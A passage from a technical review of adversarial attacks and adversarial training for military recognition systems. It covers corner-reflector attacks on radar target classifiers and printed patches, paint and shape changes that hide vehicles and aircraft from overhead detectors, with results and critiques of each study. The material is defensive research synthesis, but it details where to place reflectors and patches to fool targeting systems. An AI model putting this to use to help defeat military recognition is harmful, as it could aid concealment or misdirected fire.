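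Detectors need more computing because they process whole scenes. A scene of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 64 times as many pixels as an MSTAR image, and in most image networks computation grows roughly in proportion to the pixel count. Using four processors on ImageNet, Wong and colleagues found that one epoch of one-step training took 23 minutes with images shrunk to 160 pixels, 66 minutes at 352 pixels and 114 minutes at full size. If a detector normally trains for a week, ten-step training would take about eight to eleven weeks, which makes shortcuts tempting.

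Attacks on physical objects need more passes through the network. If the program renders a painted vehicle in 3D and averages each of the ten steps over 20 views, the search needs 200 pairs of passes instead of ten, plus rendering time. Simplifying the attack doesn't necessarily reduce the computation. The radar reflectors of Peng and colleagues have only 21 numbers to adjust, but each adjustment still needs a pass through the network.

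### The cost on a drone or satellite

Adversarial training doesn't change how much computing a given network needs to classify an image. That amount rises when developers choose a larger network to recover accuracy, which Wickramasinghe and colleagues say is often necessary. Among the networks Debenedetti and colleagues trained, the smallest needs 10.5 billion operations per image and the largest 77.6 billion.

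Developers can avoid some of this by using more computing for training. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network half the most efficient size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computing. With the same amount of training as the previous record-holder, which had 267 million weights, they also trained a network with 79 million weights that was about one point more robust. A military that puts the same model on thousands of drones would need to train it only once.

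Wickramasinghe and colleagues instead shrank networks after adversarial training, for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits developers can configure for one task. Their program estimates how much time or hardware removing each channel (a group of weights that produces one output map) would save, and how important the channel is to the network. It removes the channel with the best ratio of savings to importance, then tests the network against 20-step PGD. It repeats this until robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value. The smaller network then goes through ten more epochs of adversarial training, and the program stores the network's weights as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. The table shows the results on MSTAR at a budget of 8/255, before and after these changes.

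| Network | Size (MB) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 228.12 → 12.50 | 92.29 → 92.41 | 75.42 → 73.11 |
| Attn-CNN | 1.96 → 0.54 | 97.57 → 97.48 | 75.71 → 73.77 |
| Two-Stream | 1.01 → 0.18 | 94.76 → 94.06 | 83.79 → 82.47 |

AlexNet shrank the most, by 18.3 times, but it is a general-purpose design from 2012 that is far larger than this task requires. The two designs made for radar shrank by 3.6 and 5.6 times. In all three cases, 8-bit storage alone accounts for a factor of between 2.7 and 4. AlexNet lost 2.3 percentage points of robust accuracy, or 56 of the 2,425 test images. Some of that loss may be chance, since one shrunken version of Attn-CNN scored higher than the original.

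Before any shrinking, the smallest network, Two-Stream, was the most robust, eight points ahead of an AlexNet more than 200 times its size. On MSTAR, at least, a network's design matters more than its capacity.

The reported speed gains of up to 68 times compare a shrunken network on the FPGA with the full network on an ordinary processor. The FPGA was 1.8 times as fast as a graphics card running the same shrunken AlexNet (0.22 against 0.40 milliseconds per image) and used about a fifth of the energy. Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tried a smaller FPGA with as much on-chip memory as a chip built for use in space, where shrinking Attn-CNN cut its time per image from 17.4 to 5.0 milliseconds. At those speeds, a radar scene with 1,000 candidate objects would take 5 seconds instead of 17.

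All the "before" networks had already gone through adversarial training, and the study included no ordinarily trained networks for comparison. It therefore shows that a robust radar network can be made small, but not how much larger than an ordinary one it had to be to start with.

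## Radar target classifiers

Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained all of their small radar networks against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that alters an image's pixels. A crew on the ground can't change the pixels, but it can bolt a metal corner reflector to a tank's hull, and the radar records the bright echo as part of the tank. Radar classifiers need training that matches such physical changes, but researchers have so far tested that training only in simulation.

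### What a reflector does to a radar image

Peng and colleagues treat an attacker's reflector as one more scattering centre, alongside the corners and plates that return most of a vehicle's echo. Without its factors for shape, the attributed scattering centre model, which dates from 1999, is

E(f, φ) = Σᵢ Aᵢ · exp( −j · 4πf · (xᵢ cos φ + yᵢ sin φ) / c )

Here E is the returned signal at frequency f when the radar views the scene from angle φ. The sum runs over all scattering centres. Aᵢ is the strength of a centre, xᵢ and yᵢ are its positions along and across the line of sight, c is the speed of light, and j is the square root of −1. The exponential gives the phase of the returning wave, which depends on how far the wave has travelled.

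The full model multiplies each term by factors for the object's shape. One describes how the echo's strength changes with frequency. The strength rises for three plates that meet in a corner, stays level for a sphere and falls for the tip of a sharp corner. Other factors describe the object's length, its orientation, and how fast the echo fades as the angle changes. Peng and colleagues computed an attack and then altered the model's parameters to see which mattered. Changing the strength, position, length or orientation affected the attack, but changing the frequency behaviour or the fading made no difference. An attacker therefore needs no special material but does have to put the reflector in the right place.

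To form an image, the radar collects E over a band of frequencies and a short arc of its flight path, which for MSTAR were about 0.59 gigahertz and 3 degrees. A computer then reduces the weight of the data at the edges and applies a Fourier transform, which converts measurements by frequency and angle into brightness by position. MSTAR's pixels are about 0.2 metres apart, but the radar can only resolve 0.3 metres, so even a tiny reflector brightens a patch of several pixels, with faint ripples around it called side lobes. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, 99% of one reflector's energy fell on about 50 of the 7,744 pixels. PGD raises or lowers each pixel regardless of its neighbours, which produces a pattern that a few reflectors can't reproduce.

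Routine image processing also removes faint pixel changes more easily than the effects of reflectors. Peng and colleagues limited PGD to the average change that one reflector causes, about 0.8 brightness levels per pixel, and attacked eight ordinarily trained networks. PGD caused errors on 42.4% of images, but on only 3.1% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. One reflector caused errors on 53.7% of images before the same filter and 40.1% after it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PGD, since its usual limit of 8 levels is ten times as large, and changes of that size would probably survive filtering better.

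Peng and colleagues simulate a reflector by computing the brightness of its echo and adding it to the brightness of the vehicle image. Real echoes add as waves, so two in the same pixel can partly cancel, and a real reflector may darken some pixels as well as brighten others.

### Training against PGD

PGD training works well on MSTAR against PGD itself. The figures below show the percentage of test images that ResNet18, a general-purpose image classifier, identified correctly. They come from a 2021 benchmark of defences, which *FACTUAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used for comparison with its own method.

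| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| PGD | 86.2 | 79.1 | 70.0 |
| TRADES | 90.9 | 80.9 | 66.0 |
| Self-supervised robust pre-training | 95.1 | 80.9 | 60.7 |
| The same, followed by one-step adversarial training | 97.0 | 95.4 | 92.2 |

PGD training raised accuracy under attack by 77 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 11 points. Pre-training without labels reduced this drop. In this first stage, the network learns to produce similar internal representations for an image and an attacked copy of it, and only afterwards learns to classify the vehicles. One kind of self-supervised pre-training raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 2% to 29%, even without attacked images in training.

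The 95.4% in the last row probably overstates that network's robustness. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, left the same network with 88.3%. The two attacks limit their changes differently, so the gap is hard to interpret exactly, but PGD must have missed some of the changes that fool the network.

The loss of clean accuracy also varies a good deal between studies. In Peng and colleagues' study, AConvNet lost only 1.6 points at half the budget, 4/255. The smaller budget and the choice of network probably each explain part of the difference, but neither study varied the two separately.

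### Training on reflectors

None of this helps much against reflectors. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues described earlier, only training on simulated reflectors gave AConvNet much protection.

The full attack takes a lot of computation because it starts from 100 random arrangements of reflectors and improves each one for up to 90 rounds, stopping early if the network's confidence in the correct type drops below 10%. Averaged over the eight ordinary networks, it caused errors on 53.7% of images with one reflector, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. In a smaller test, long objects such as cylinders and edges worked better than compact ones (57.5% against 22.4%) because their echoes cover more pixels.

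The full search would require up to 9,000 candidate images for each training image. For training, Peng and colleagues cut it to a single starting arrangement of three reflectors and 20 rounds, which reduced the number of candidates by a factor of 450. This takes about as many passes through the network as 20-step PGD, plus the work of forming the radar image. They then tested the trained network against the full attack, which makes the result more convincing because that search is far stronger than the one used in training.

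The table gives the change in accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points, and each network's average confidence in its wrong answers.

| Attack in the test | Change after PGD training | Change after reflector training | Confidence, ordinary (%) | Confidence, PGD-trained (%) | Confidence, reflector-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reflector | −0.3 | +41.2 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 71.6 |
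| Two reflectors | +1.7 | +44.9 | 90.4 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Three reflectors | +2.8 | +38.2 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 80.7 |
| PGD, 4/255 | +44.6 | −28.5 | 89.6 | 66.6 | 87.2 |

Across the three reflector tests, reflector training raised accuracy by an average of 41.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for PGD training. Training on three reflectors also protected against one or two. The reflector-trained network was less confident in its remaining errors, but its confidence was still 70 to 80%, too high for an operator to notice that something is wrong.

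The choice of network may exaggerate the contrast, because AConvNet is unusually resistant to very faint pixel changes. When PGD could change each pixel by no more than the average change from three reflectors, about 1.4 levels, it fooled AConvNet on 5.3% of images, while the reflectors fooled it on 91.9%. For DenseNet121, the rates were 99.6% for PGD and 81.7% for the reflectors. PGD training might protect a network like DenseNet121 somewhat better against reflectors, but Peng and colleagues did not test this.

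The networks also mistook each vehicle type mostly for two to five others, which were roughly the same for every network. Earlier studies with pixel attacks had found that networks usually mistook the D7 bulldozer for a ZIL-131 truck, a ZSU-234 anti-aircraft gun or a T-62 tank. Mistaking it for the gun or the tank could draw fire onto the bulldozer, which already serves as a look-alike in tests.

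### Training on both attacks at once

Training on reflectors alone made AConvNet more vulnerable to PGD, which is a reason to train on both attacks. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Army Research Laboratory, did so with ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18. They took 27,000 random crops from the MSTAR training images and made two altered copies of each, one with PGD at 8/255 and seven steps and the other with three simulated reflectors on the vehicle, for a total of 81,000 images. The network first learned to represent images of the same vehicle type similarly, whether or not they were altered, and images of different types differently. It then learned to name the types.

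The resulting network correctly identified 99.7% of unaltered images and 89.6% of those attacked with PGD. On PGD and reflector images together, it reached 94.4%, compared with 44.5% for an ordinary ResNet50. Wang and colleagues define robust accuracy as accuracy on attacks that the network has already seen. The test images were new, but both attacks had appeared in training with the same kind of settings. They report no test with more PGD steps, a larger budget, more reflectors or an attack designed against the finished network.

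The reflector attack also appears to have been weak. In the 2021 benchmark, PGD at 8/255 cut an ordinary ResNet50's accuracy to 1.7%. If PGD did similar damage here and each attack produced half of the attacked images, the ordinary network kept about 87% accuracy against the reflectors alone. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, three reflectors cut a ResNet50's accuracy to less than 15%. Wang and colleagues kept their reflectors on the vehicle and ran the search for only 10 rounds, which may explain the difference. Their result shows that a network can learn to resist two different attacks with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but it is unclear how well the network would resist reflectors as effective as those of Peng and colleagues.

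The comparison with earlier defences also does not hold up well. Wang and colleagues report 60.5% for standard adversarial training on both unaltered and attacked images. That matches the 2021 benchmark's result for a small set of ship images, but the benchmark's MSTAR figures are 86.2% on unaltered images and 79.1% on attacked ones. They also leave out the benchmark's best method, which scored 95.4% under PGD, higher than their own 89.6%. Their network and enlarged training set also differ from the benchmark's, so the gains over older methods may not come from the new method.

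### Reflectors that work from every side

Both of these studies chose new reflectors for each image, whereas *SAIPAS* looks for one arrangement that works from every side. The attack uses four corner reflectors, each with three square plates 0.3 metres wide that meet at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. Each reflector sends back a strong echo over about 90 degrees, so four of them at right angles to each other cover the full circle. The program models 15 paths the pulse can take between the plates, with one, two or three bounces, and passes the echo through the steps a real radar uses to form an image.

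A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates, then sets 13 numbers: each reflector's two position coordinates and tilt, and one rotation for the whole group. It tries 40 arrangements in each of 60 rounds and scores each arrangement on images spaced about 10 degrees apart.

| Situation | Share of correct answers that the attack turned into errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Four reflectors, random positions | 7.4 |
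| Three reflectors, angle unknown | 40.7 |
| Four reflectors, angle unknown | 69.1 |
| Eight reflectors, angle unknown | 82.2 |
| One reflector, angle known to within 45 degrees | 47.3 |
| One reflector, angle known exactly | 99.2 |

All these figures are for AConvNet, attacked by someone who has the model. The last figure overstates how well the attack works, because the search and the test used the same image. The first figure shows that randomly placed reflectors rarely cause errors, so a developer who scatters reflectors at random over the training images will show the network few images that it gets wrong. Training has to search for harmful positions, as Peng and colleagues did.

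*SAIPAS* includes no robustly trained network. All five of its networks had ordinary training with random shifts, rotations, scaling and noise. There is some reason to expect that reflector training would help. The reflectors in *SAIPAS* are at most about half as bright as a target's brightest point, and from most directions the radar sees only one of them strongly. The reflector-trained AConvNet of Peng and colleagues kept 80.8% accuracy against a single reflector that could be as bright as the target's brightest point, with its position chosen separately for each image. However, *SAIPAS* also allows reflectors on the ground beside the vehicle, where Peng and colleagues' reflectors seldom started, so the benefit is uncertain without a direct test.

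To train against *SAIPAS* itself, a developer would have to repeat its search as the model's weights change. Each search tries 2,400 arrangements for one vehicle type and simulates a radar image for every arrangement and viewing angle. Searching only every few epochs would reduce the computation, but stored arrangements, like stored adversarial images, become less effective as the model changes.

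An attacker without access to the model does less well but can still cause errors. When Peng and colleagues computed three reflectors on one network and tried them on another, an average of 25.7% of the images caused errors, compared with 1.3% for PGD changes of the same average size. Reflectors that *SAIPAS* fitted to AConvNet fooled AlexNet in 76.9% of cases, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. MobileNetV2 was the most resistant, whichever network the attack was computed on.

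### Robustness that comes from the background

A network that identifies vehicles partly by the grass around them will often give the same answer when an attack alters only the vehicle, so it scores as robust. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) call this "negative robustness" and present an attack designed to exploit it. The attack places nine points on the image, one on the vehicle and eight around it, and stretches the picture by shifting them in ways that raise the network's loss. The centre point can move only a little, the outer points further.

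Across eight ordinary networks, the warping turned 78.6% of correct answers into errors, compared with 73.0% for PGD. Zhang and colleagues also tested a ResNet trained against PGD. The training cut PGD's success rate from 79.1% to 48.3%, but the warping's only from 81.7% to 63.0%. Randomized smoothing barely helped against the warping, which still succeeded 79.7% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. PGD fooled the ordinary ResNet on 79% of images in this study and on about 98% in the 2021 benchmark, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have run a weaker version of the attack. They also split MSTAR into training and test images at random. Since the dataset has an image for roughly every degree of rotation, most test images are nearly identical to images in the training set.

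The experiment only indirectly supports the idea of negative robustness. The warping moves the vehicle as well as the ground, and its success rate generally rose when Zhang and colleagues loosened the limit on warping either one. Their other evidence is a set of heat maps in which the network's attention falls mostly on the background. The work on MSTAR's background described earlier is stronger evidence, because a network there identified 73% of vehicles with the vehicles blanked out.

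If the idea is right, it casts doubt on the reflector training in particular. Wang and colleagues put every training reflector on the vehicle, and those of Peng and colleagues start on the vehicle or its shadow. The ground further out stays mostly unaltered, so a network could lower its loss by relying more on the grass. Some of the 41-point gain may come from this, and that part would disappear on a different field. PGD training is less exposed to this problem because PGD alters the ground too. Blanking out the vehicles would test whether the reflector-trained network still identifies them more often than an ordinary one does. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a check.

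### Range profiles

Some radars identify targets without forming an image. They measure a range profile, a row of numbers giving the echo's strength at each distance along the line of sight. This takes a single look, whereas imaging needs a long stretch of flight path, so range profiles suit fast or approaching targets.

The scattering formula covers this case too. With φ fixed at zero, the position across the line of sight drops out:

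E(f) = Σᵢ Aᵢ · exp( −j · 4πf · xᵢ / c )

A Fourier transform over frequency then puts each scattering centre at its distance xᵢ, in a cell of length c/2B, where B is the bandwidth. MSTAR's bandwidth is 0.59 gigahertz, so a cell is about 0.25 metres long, and a seven-metre vehicle facing the radar fills about 28 cells.

An attacker has an easier task here in some ways than with images. One reflector changes one or two of the 28 numbers that describe the vehicle, but fewer than 1% of the pixels in an image. The reflector's sideways position hardly matters, because everything at the same distance from the radar falls into the same range cell. An enemy with a transmitter that replays the radar's pulse after chosen delays could add false peaks at several distances without touching the vehicle.

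The profile is also unstable. At MSTAR's wavelength of 3 centimetres, two equally strong echoes in the same cell, from points two metres apart across the line of sight, can change from reinforcing each other to cancelling when the vehicle turns by about 0.2 degrees. A network that learns from profiles therefore has to cope with large natural changes even without an attack, and its developer needs profiles from very many angles.

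In principle, a developer could adapt the training of Peng and colleagues to range profiles. The search would involve fewer numbers, since a reflector in a profile needs little more than a strength and a distance to describe it. But Peng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, *SAIPAS*, and Zhang and colleagues used only images in their experiments, so their percentages don't apply to range-profile classifiers.

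### Measured vehicles, simulated attacks

All four studies use real vehicle images measured in the 1990s, but the attacks on them are simulated. *SAIPAS* notes that the literature contains no validated attack on a radar recognition system in actual flight. Peng and colleagues named real-world validation as future work in 2022. The warping is even further from practice. Zhang and colleagues call it challenging to carry out physically and suggest false echoes from a jammer as one possible way to do it.

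The electromagnetic model in *SAIPAS* agrees closely with measurements of an isolated reflector, but it is weaker on how the reflector, vehicle and radar interact. It leaves out pulses that bounce between the hull and the reflector, and it ignores the hull blocking a reflector from view, which would weaken the attack from some directions. *SAIPAS* also assumes that the crew knows the radar's specifications and can place each reflector precisely. The best positions may block hatches or sights, and the arrangement loses some of its effect if the vehicle moves relative to its background.

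Some of the attacks simulated in the central experiment are also physically impossible. Peng and colleagues let reflectors start in the radar shadow, and found that the shadow was among the most vulnerable parts of the image. *SAIPAS* objects that nothing in the shadow sends back an echo, because the pulse doesn't reach it. The simulated attack is therefore stronger than a crew could make it, and part of the training uses images that no radar would record.

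Real attackers also have options that the simulations omit. A crew could cover a tank's brightest corners with radar-absorbing material, which removes scattering centres instead of adding them. Peng and colleagues only added echoes in training, so their results don't show how well the trained network would recognise a tank with some of its usual bright points missing.

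## Object detectors in drone, aircraft and satellite imagery

Unlike the radar classifiers in the last section, a detector for drone or satellite images must find vehicles before classifying them, so an attacker can try to make it miss a tank entirely. Researchers have adapted adversarial training to detectors, but they have tested it almost entirely on ground-level photographs.

### What an attack can aim at

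Most of the studies below use detectors from the YOLO family, whose loss has one part for presence (whether a box holds any object), one for class, and one for the position and size of the box. Other designs merge the first two by counting "background" as an extra class. All the parts depend on a large base network that extracts features from the image, and only the final layers are separate.

An attack on an object detector can target the predicted class or box. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, changed photographs by a few brightness levels per pixel, which made detectors miss objects, misclassify them, or report objects that weren't there. Changes computed to spoil the class also made the boxes less accurate, and changes computed to move the boxes also caused wrong classes, because both predictions come from the same base network.

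An attacker can easily cause position errors on small targets. If a box 34 pixels square shifts by 7 pixels sideways and 7 pixels down, its overlap with the true box is only 46% of their combined area, which counts as an error under the usual 50% threshold. The same shift leaves a 300-pixel box with 91% overlap. In military use, a box that is 7 pixels off still directs an operator to the right vehicle, but if an attack suppresses the presence score, the detector doesn't report the vehicle at all. A defender who can't protect everything equally therefore has most reason to protect the presence score, although mAP treats misplaced and missing boxes alike.

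### Training a detector on the worse of two attacks

The obvious way to train a detector adversarially is to add up the parts of the loss and attack the sum. Zhang and Wang found a problem with this. For many pixels, the class loss and the position loss call for changes in opposite directions, and the two gradients also differ in size. They therefore computed a separate attack on each loss and trained on whichever did more damage:

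1. **Random start.** The program adds a random amount of up to 8 brightness levels to each pixel.
2. **Class attack.** It takes one step of 8 levels in the direction that raises the class loss, then cuts the result back to the budget of 8.
3. **Position attack.** From the same starting image, it takes one step that raises the position loss and cuts that back too.
4. **Comparison.** It computes the full loss, class plus position, on both altered images and keeps the image with the higher value.
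5. **Weight update.** It adjusts the weights to lower the full loss on that image, with the original labels and boxes.

Each batch needs four forward and three backward passes instead of one of each, roughly three times the computation of ordinary training. The training attacks use single steps, which can lead to the sudden collapse described earlier. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the trained detectors' scores stayed roughly level when Zhang and Wang increased the number of PGD steps in their tests.

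The table shows mAP, in percent, on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object. The attacks had a budget of 8/255. Other researchers had already published DAG, an attack on class scores.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack on class | Attack on position | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Attack on the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
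| Attack on class only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 |
| Attack on position only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| Stronger of the two attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 |

Training on whichever attack was stronger gave the best protection against class attacks and roughly matched the best alternative elsewhere. Training on attacks against the summed losses did worst on unaltered images and was never the best under attack. Even the best method lowered the detector's score on unaltered images by 24 points, or a third. On MS-COCO, a harder set with 80 object classes, mAP under a different published attack rose from 2.8% to 16.5%, while mAP on unaltered images fell from 39.8% to 27.8%. Zhang and Wang list small objects among the cases their robust detectors still got wrong, which is a bad sign for imagery in which nearly every target is small.

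Later work refined the choice of what to attack. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) also reports that attacking the total loss worked no better than attacking the class loss alone, and keeps only the stronger of the two attacks. Because one part of the loss can grow very large and outweigh the rest, *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) spreads the attack evenly over the objects and classes in a scene. Zhang and Wang's detector had no separate presence loss. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) adds that loss to the training, which makes it the closest of these methods to what a military detector needs.

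*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) uses a network that first estimates whether an image is clean or attacked, then adjusts its weights accordingly. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), this beats earlier adversarial training on both kinds of image but still leaves a gap of at least 20 points of mAP between clean and attacked images. Attackers can also target the estimate itself.

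### Altitude, blur and rotation

When a drone flies twice as high with the same lens, a vehicle covers half as many pixels in each direction. The median labelled person or vehicle in VisDrone, a large public collection of drone photographs, is 34 pixels across. The table shows how many pixels a few lengths cover at three resolutions.

| Ground covered by one pixel | Tank, 7 m long | Roof patch, 1.19 m long | Painted block, 15 cm wide |
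|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 140 | 24 | 3 |
| 12.5 cm | 56 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 30 cm | 23 | 4 | 0.5 |

A camera averages any detail smaller than a pixel into one colour, so a finely drawn pattern turns into a smudge as the aircraft climbs. A developer who knows the sensor's resolution can therefore blur and shrink each pattern to that resolution during training, and avoid training against attacks that no camera at that height would record. The developer would have to repeat this for every altitude at which the drone will fly, because a pattern that is harmless at 30 centimetres per pixel may work at 5 centimetres.

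Higher altitude also makes vehicles harder to detect. When a detector already struggles to find them, as van Lier and colleagues' infrared detector did at 4,500 metres, a vehicle's crew gains little from an adversarial pattern.

Seen from above, a vehicle can also point in any direction. Most detectors draw boxes aligned with the edges of the image, so when a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide sits at 45 degrees to those edges, more than half of its box is ground. The detector therefore learns features of the surroundings as well as the vehicle, which lets an attacker mislead it by altering the ground instead of the vehicle.

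### Patches on aircraft

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, a Dutch team that included members from the Ministry of Defence, tried to hide parked aircraft from YOLOv2. They cut the DOTA dataset's roughly 2,800 large satellite and aerial images into tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A program placed one pattern on every aircraft in 2,200 training tiles, rotated it to a random angle each time and adjusted its pixels to lower the highest presence score in the tile. The finished patches are mostly circular designs, since those look the same from every angle.

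Any patch hides part of the aircraft, so each one was compared with a random-noise patch of the same size. Patch sizes are given as fractions of the width and height of the aircraft's bounding box.

| Patch | AP with random noise (%) | AP with the computed pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 by 0.2, on the aircraft | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 by 0.1, on the aircraft | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| 0.2 by 0.2, beside the aircraft | 99.0 | 83.3 |

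The small patch covers 1% of the box, or a 1.5-metre square on a fighter 15 metres long. The large patch lowered AP further, but about half of its effect came from covering the aircraft. A less colourful version of the small patch was much less effective, and two smaller patches did no better than one. Adhikari and colleagues used the detector's own detections on the unaltered images as ground truth, so AP starts at 100% by definition and the figures don't show how many real aircraft the detector found. They tested the patches only digitally, though they expected a printed patch to have a similar effect.

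*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) also aimed to hide aircraft from detectors, but in the physical world. *CBA* (2023) placed adversarial patches in the background around the target, so the target itself doesn't have to be covered.

### Printed patches filmed from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed their patches and filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet for the car's roof, and the other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. They computed both with full access to a YOLOv3 car detector, which had an mAP of 0.50 in its original test.

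On the street, the roof patch cut the detector's average presence score for a car by 66% to 80%. In the car park, the cut was 79% for a blue car in the shade, 49% for a grey one in the sun and 25% for a white one in the sun. The car's colour and the light changed together, so the test can't separate their effects. The strips had worked better than the roof patch in digital tests (81% against 71%) but did worse on the street, where they cut the scores by 57% and 25%.

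A detector can still find a car whose score has dropped. With the usual threshold of 0.5, a car that scored 0.9 is still detected if its score falls by a quarter, but not if it falls by 80%. Du and colleagues did not film any cars with random patches, but in their digital tests, random patterns on the roof lowered scores by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. Part of the effect in the field therefore probably came from covering the roof.

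Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of Du and colleagues' experiment and also measured mAP. The detector's mAP was 56.2% on the untouched street images, 20.0% with a random roof patch and 6.0% with a computed one. Simulated weather alone lowered it to 34.2%. Woo and Lee conclude, as Du and colleagues did, that simulating weather while computing a patch doesn't help the attacker. Their average presence scores support this, but their weather-trained patches lowered mAP slightly more than the others. Their table of physical results repeats Du and colleagues' figures, so the field evidence still comes from the same three cars.

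### Paint and changed shapes

A crew can cover more of a vehicle than its roof. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, part of a project with the US Army Research Lab, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) computed patterns for whole vehicles in 3D. They then tested how well the attack still worked once they made it practical, using three kinds of detector and images at 12.5 centimetres per pixel. Their success rate is the number of vehicles the attack hid, minus the number it made visible, divided by the number the detector found in the original images.

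In realistic renderings, an unrestricted pattern succeeded on 70.0% of vehicles. Using blocks about 15 centimetres wide on the roof, which are easier to apply, reduced this to 63.8%. Leaving the windows and other working parts uncovered reduced the unrestricted pattern's rate to 44.4%. A version with all these limits and only five colours, which a crew could apply as stickers, succeeded on 44.6%. Random blocks in five colours over the whole vehicle succeeded on 20.2%. Changing the vehicle's shape without repainting it worked best, at 78.9%, but needed deformations that Yeghiazaryan and colleagues consider impractical.

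The experiments used no photographs of real painted vehicles, and the simulation is unreliable in places. The five-colour design with all the limits applied succeeded on only 12.7% of vehicles in the simpler renderer used to compute it, but on 44.6% in the better one. The detectors were also weak because they had been trained on synthetic images, and they reached an AP of 50% to 63% on real ones.

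Yeghiazaryan and colleagues say that Du and colleagues' roof patches are too small to work at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, but they didn't test this. Such a patch would still cover about 10 by 7 pixels. Whether that is enough to fool a detector determines whether developers need to train against small patches as well as paint over the whole vehicle.

### Adversarial training on overhead images

Very few researchers seem to have measured adversarial training on overhead imagery. A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found one defence study on aerial detectors, but no study that reports an adversarially trained detector's average precision on both clean and attacked images from DOTA, VisDrone or the satellite dataset xView.

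The one defence study is Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), *ARMOR: Manifold-Oriented Training for Adversarially Robust Aerial Object Detection under Data Scarcity*. Its method shares only a name with the radar work of Wickramasinghe and colleagues. Wang, Lau and colleagues used the street images of Du and colleagues, 780 for training and 63 for testing. They tried adversarially fine-tuning an existing detector, found it "highly unstable" with bad results in every setting, and published no figures for it. Their one-sentence report on this small dataset is the most direct evidence about adversarial training on aerial images.

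Instead, they propose a method that skips the search for harmful patterns. They first fine-tune the detector as usual. In the second phase, they black out everything outside the labelled boxes and put a patch of random pixels on each car. This taught the detector to treat anything that wasn't black as a car, so the third phase mixes the full images back in. The table gives the average presence score for cars and the AP, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker computed the adaptive patch against the finished detector.

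| Training | Score, no patch | Score, adaptive patch | AP, adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| The same, plus random patches | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| All three phases | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Random patches alone helped only a little, much as randomly placed reflectors rarely fooled the radar networks. Most of the gain came with the blacked-out ground.

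Under the adaptive patch, the fine-tuned detector gave cars an average score of 0.14, far below the threshold of 0.5, but its AP was 0.95 because the cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the scene. An operator could have recovered most of them by lowering the threshold. The 63 pictures all show a single street, with little else for the detector to mistake for a car. On DOTA, which has varied scenes, the large patch of Adhikari and colleagues cut AP to 5.6%, so changing the threshold would not have helped.

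Wang, Lau and colleagues also tested five variations of the adaptive attack. The strongest started from random pixels instead of an earlier patch and lowered the average score to 0.48, just under the threshold. On a real car with a printed patch, their detector scored 0.75 and the fine-tuned one 0.38. But their detector handled motion blur worse, scoring 0.65 on fast-moving toy cars without patches, while the fine-tuned one scored 0.95.

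### Looking for the patch instead

Van Etten of IQT Labs proposed leaving the vehicle detector unchanged and adding a second detector to find patches. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), he took ten patches from earlier studies, including the aircraft patches of Adhikari and colleagues, and pasted them onto 1,667 satellite image tiles. A detector trained on these tiles found the same ten patches in new images with an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of patches found with the share of detections that are correct. If this worked in general, a patch would reveal the vehicle it was meant to hide.

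In a harder second experiment, Van Etten computed 24 new patches against a detector of buses, cars, trucks and vans in VisDrone images, trained a patch detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24. The patch detector's average F1 fell to 0.68, or about 0.64 for the 14 patches it hadn't seen. Most of the unseen patches closely resembled some of the ten, but two black-and-white ones did not, and the patch detector's F1 on those was 0.13 and 0.12. One of these two was also the best of all 24 at hiding vehicles, cutting the vehicle detector's F1 from 0.55 to 0.25.

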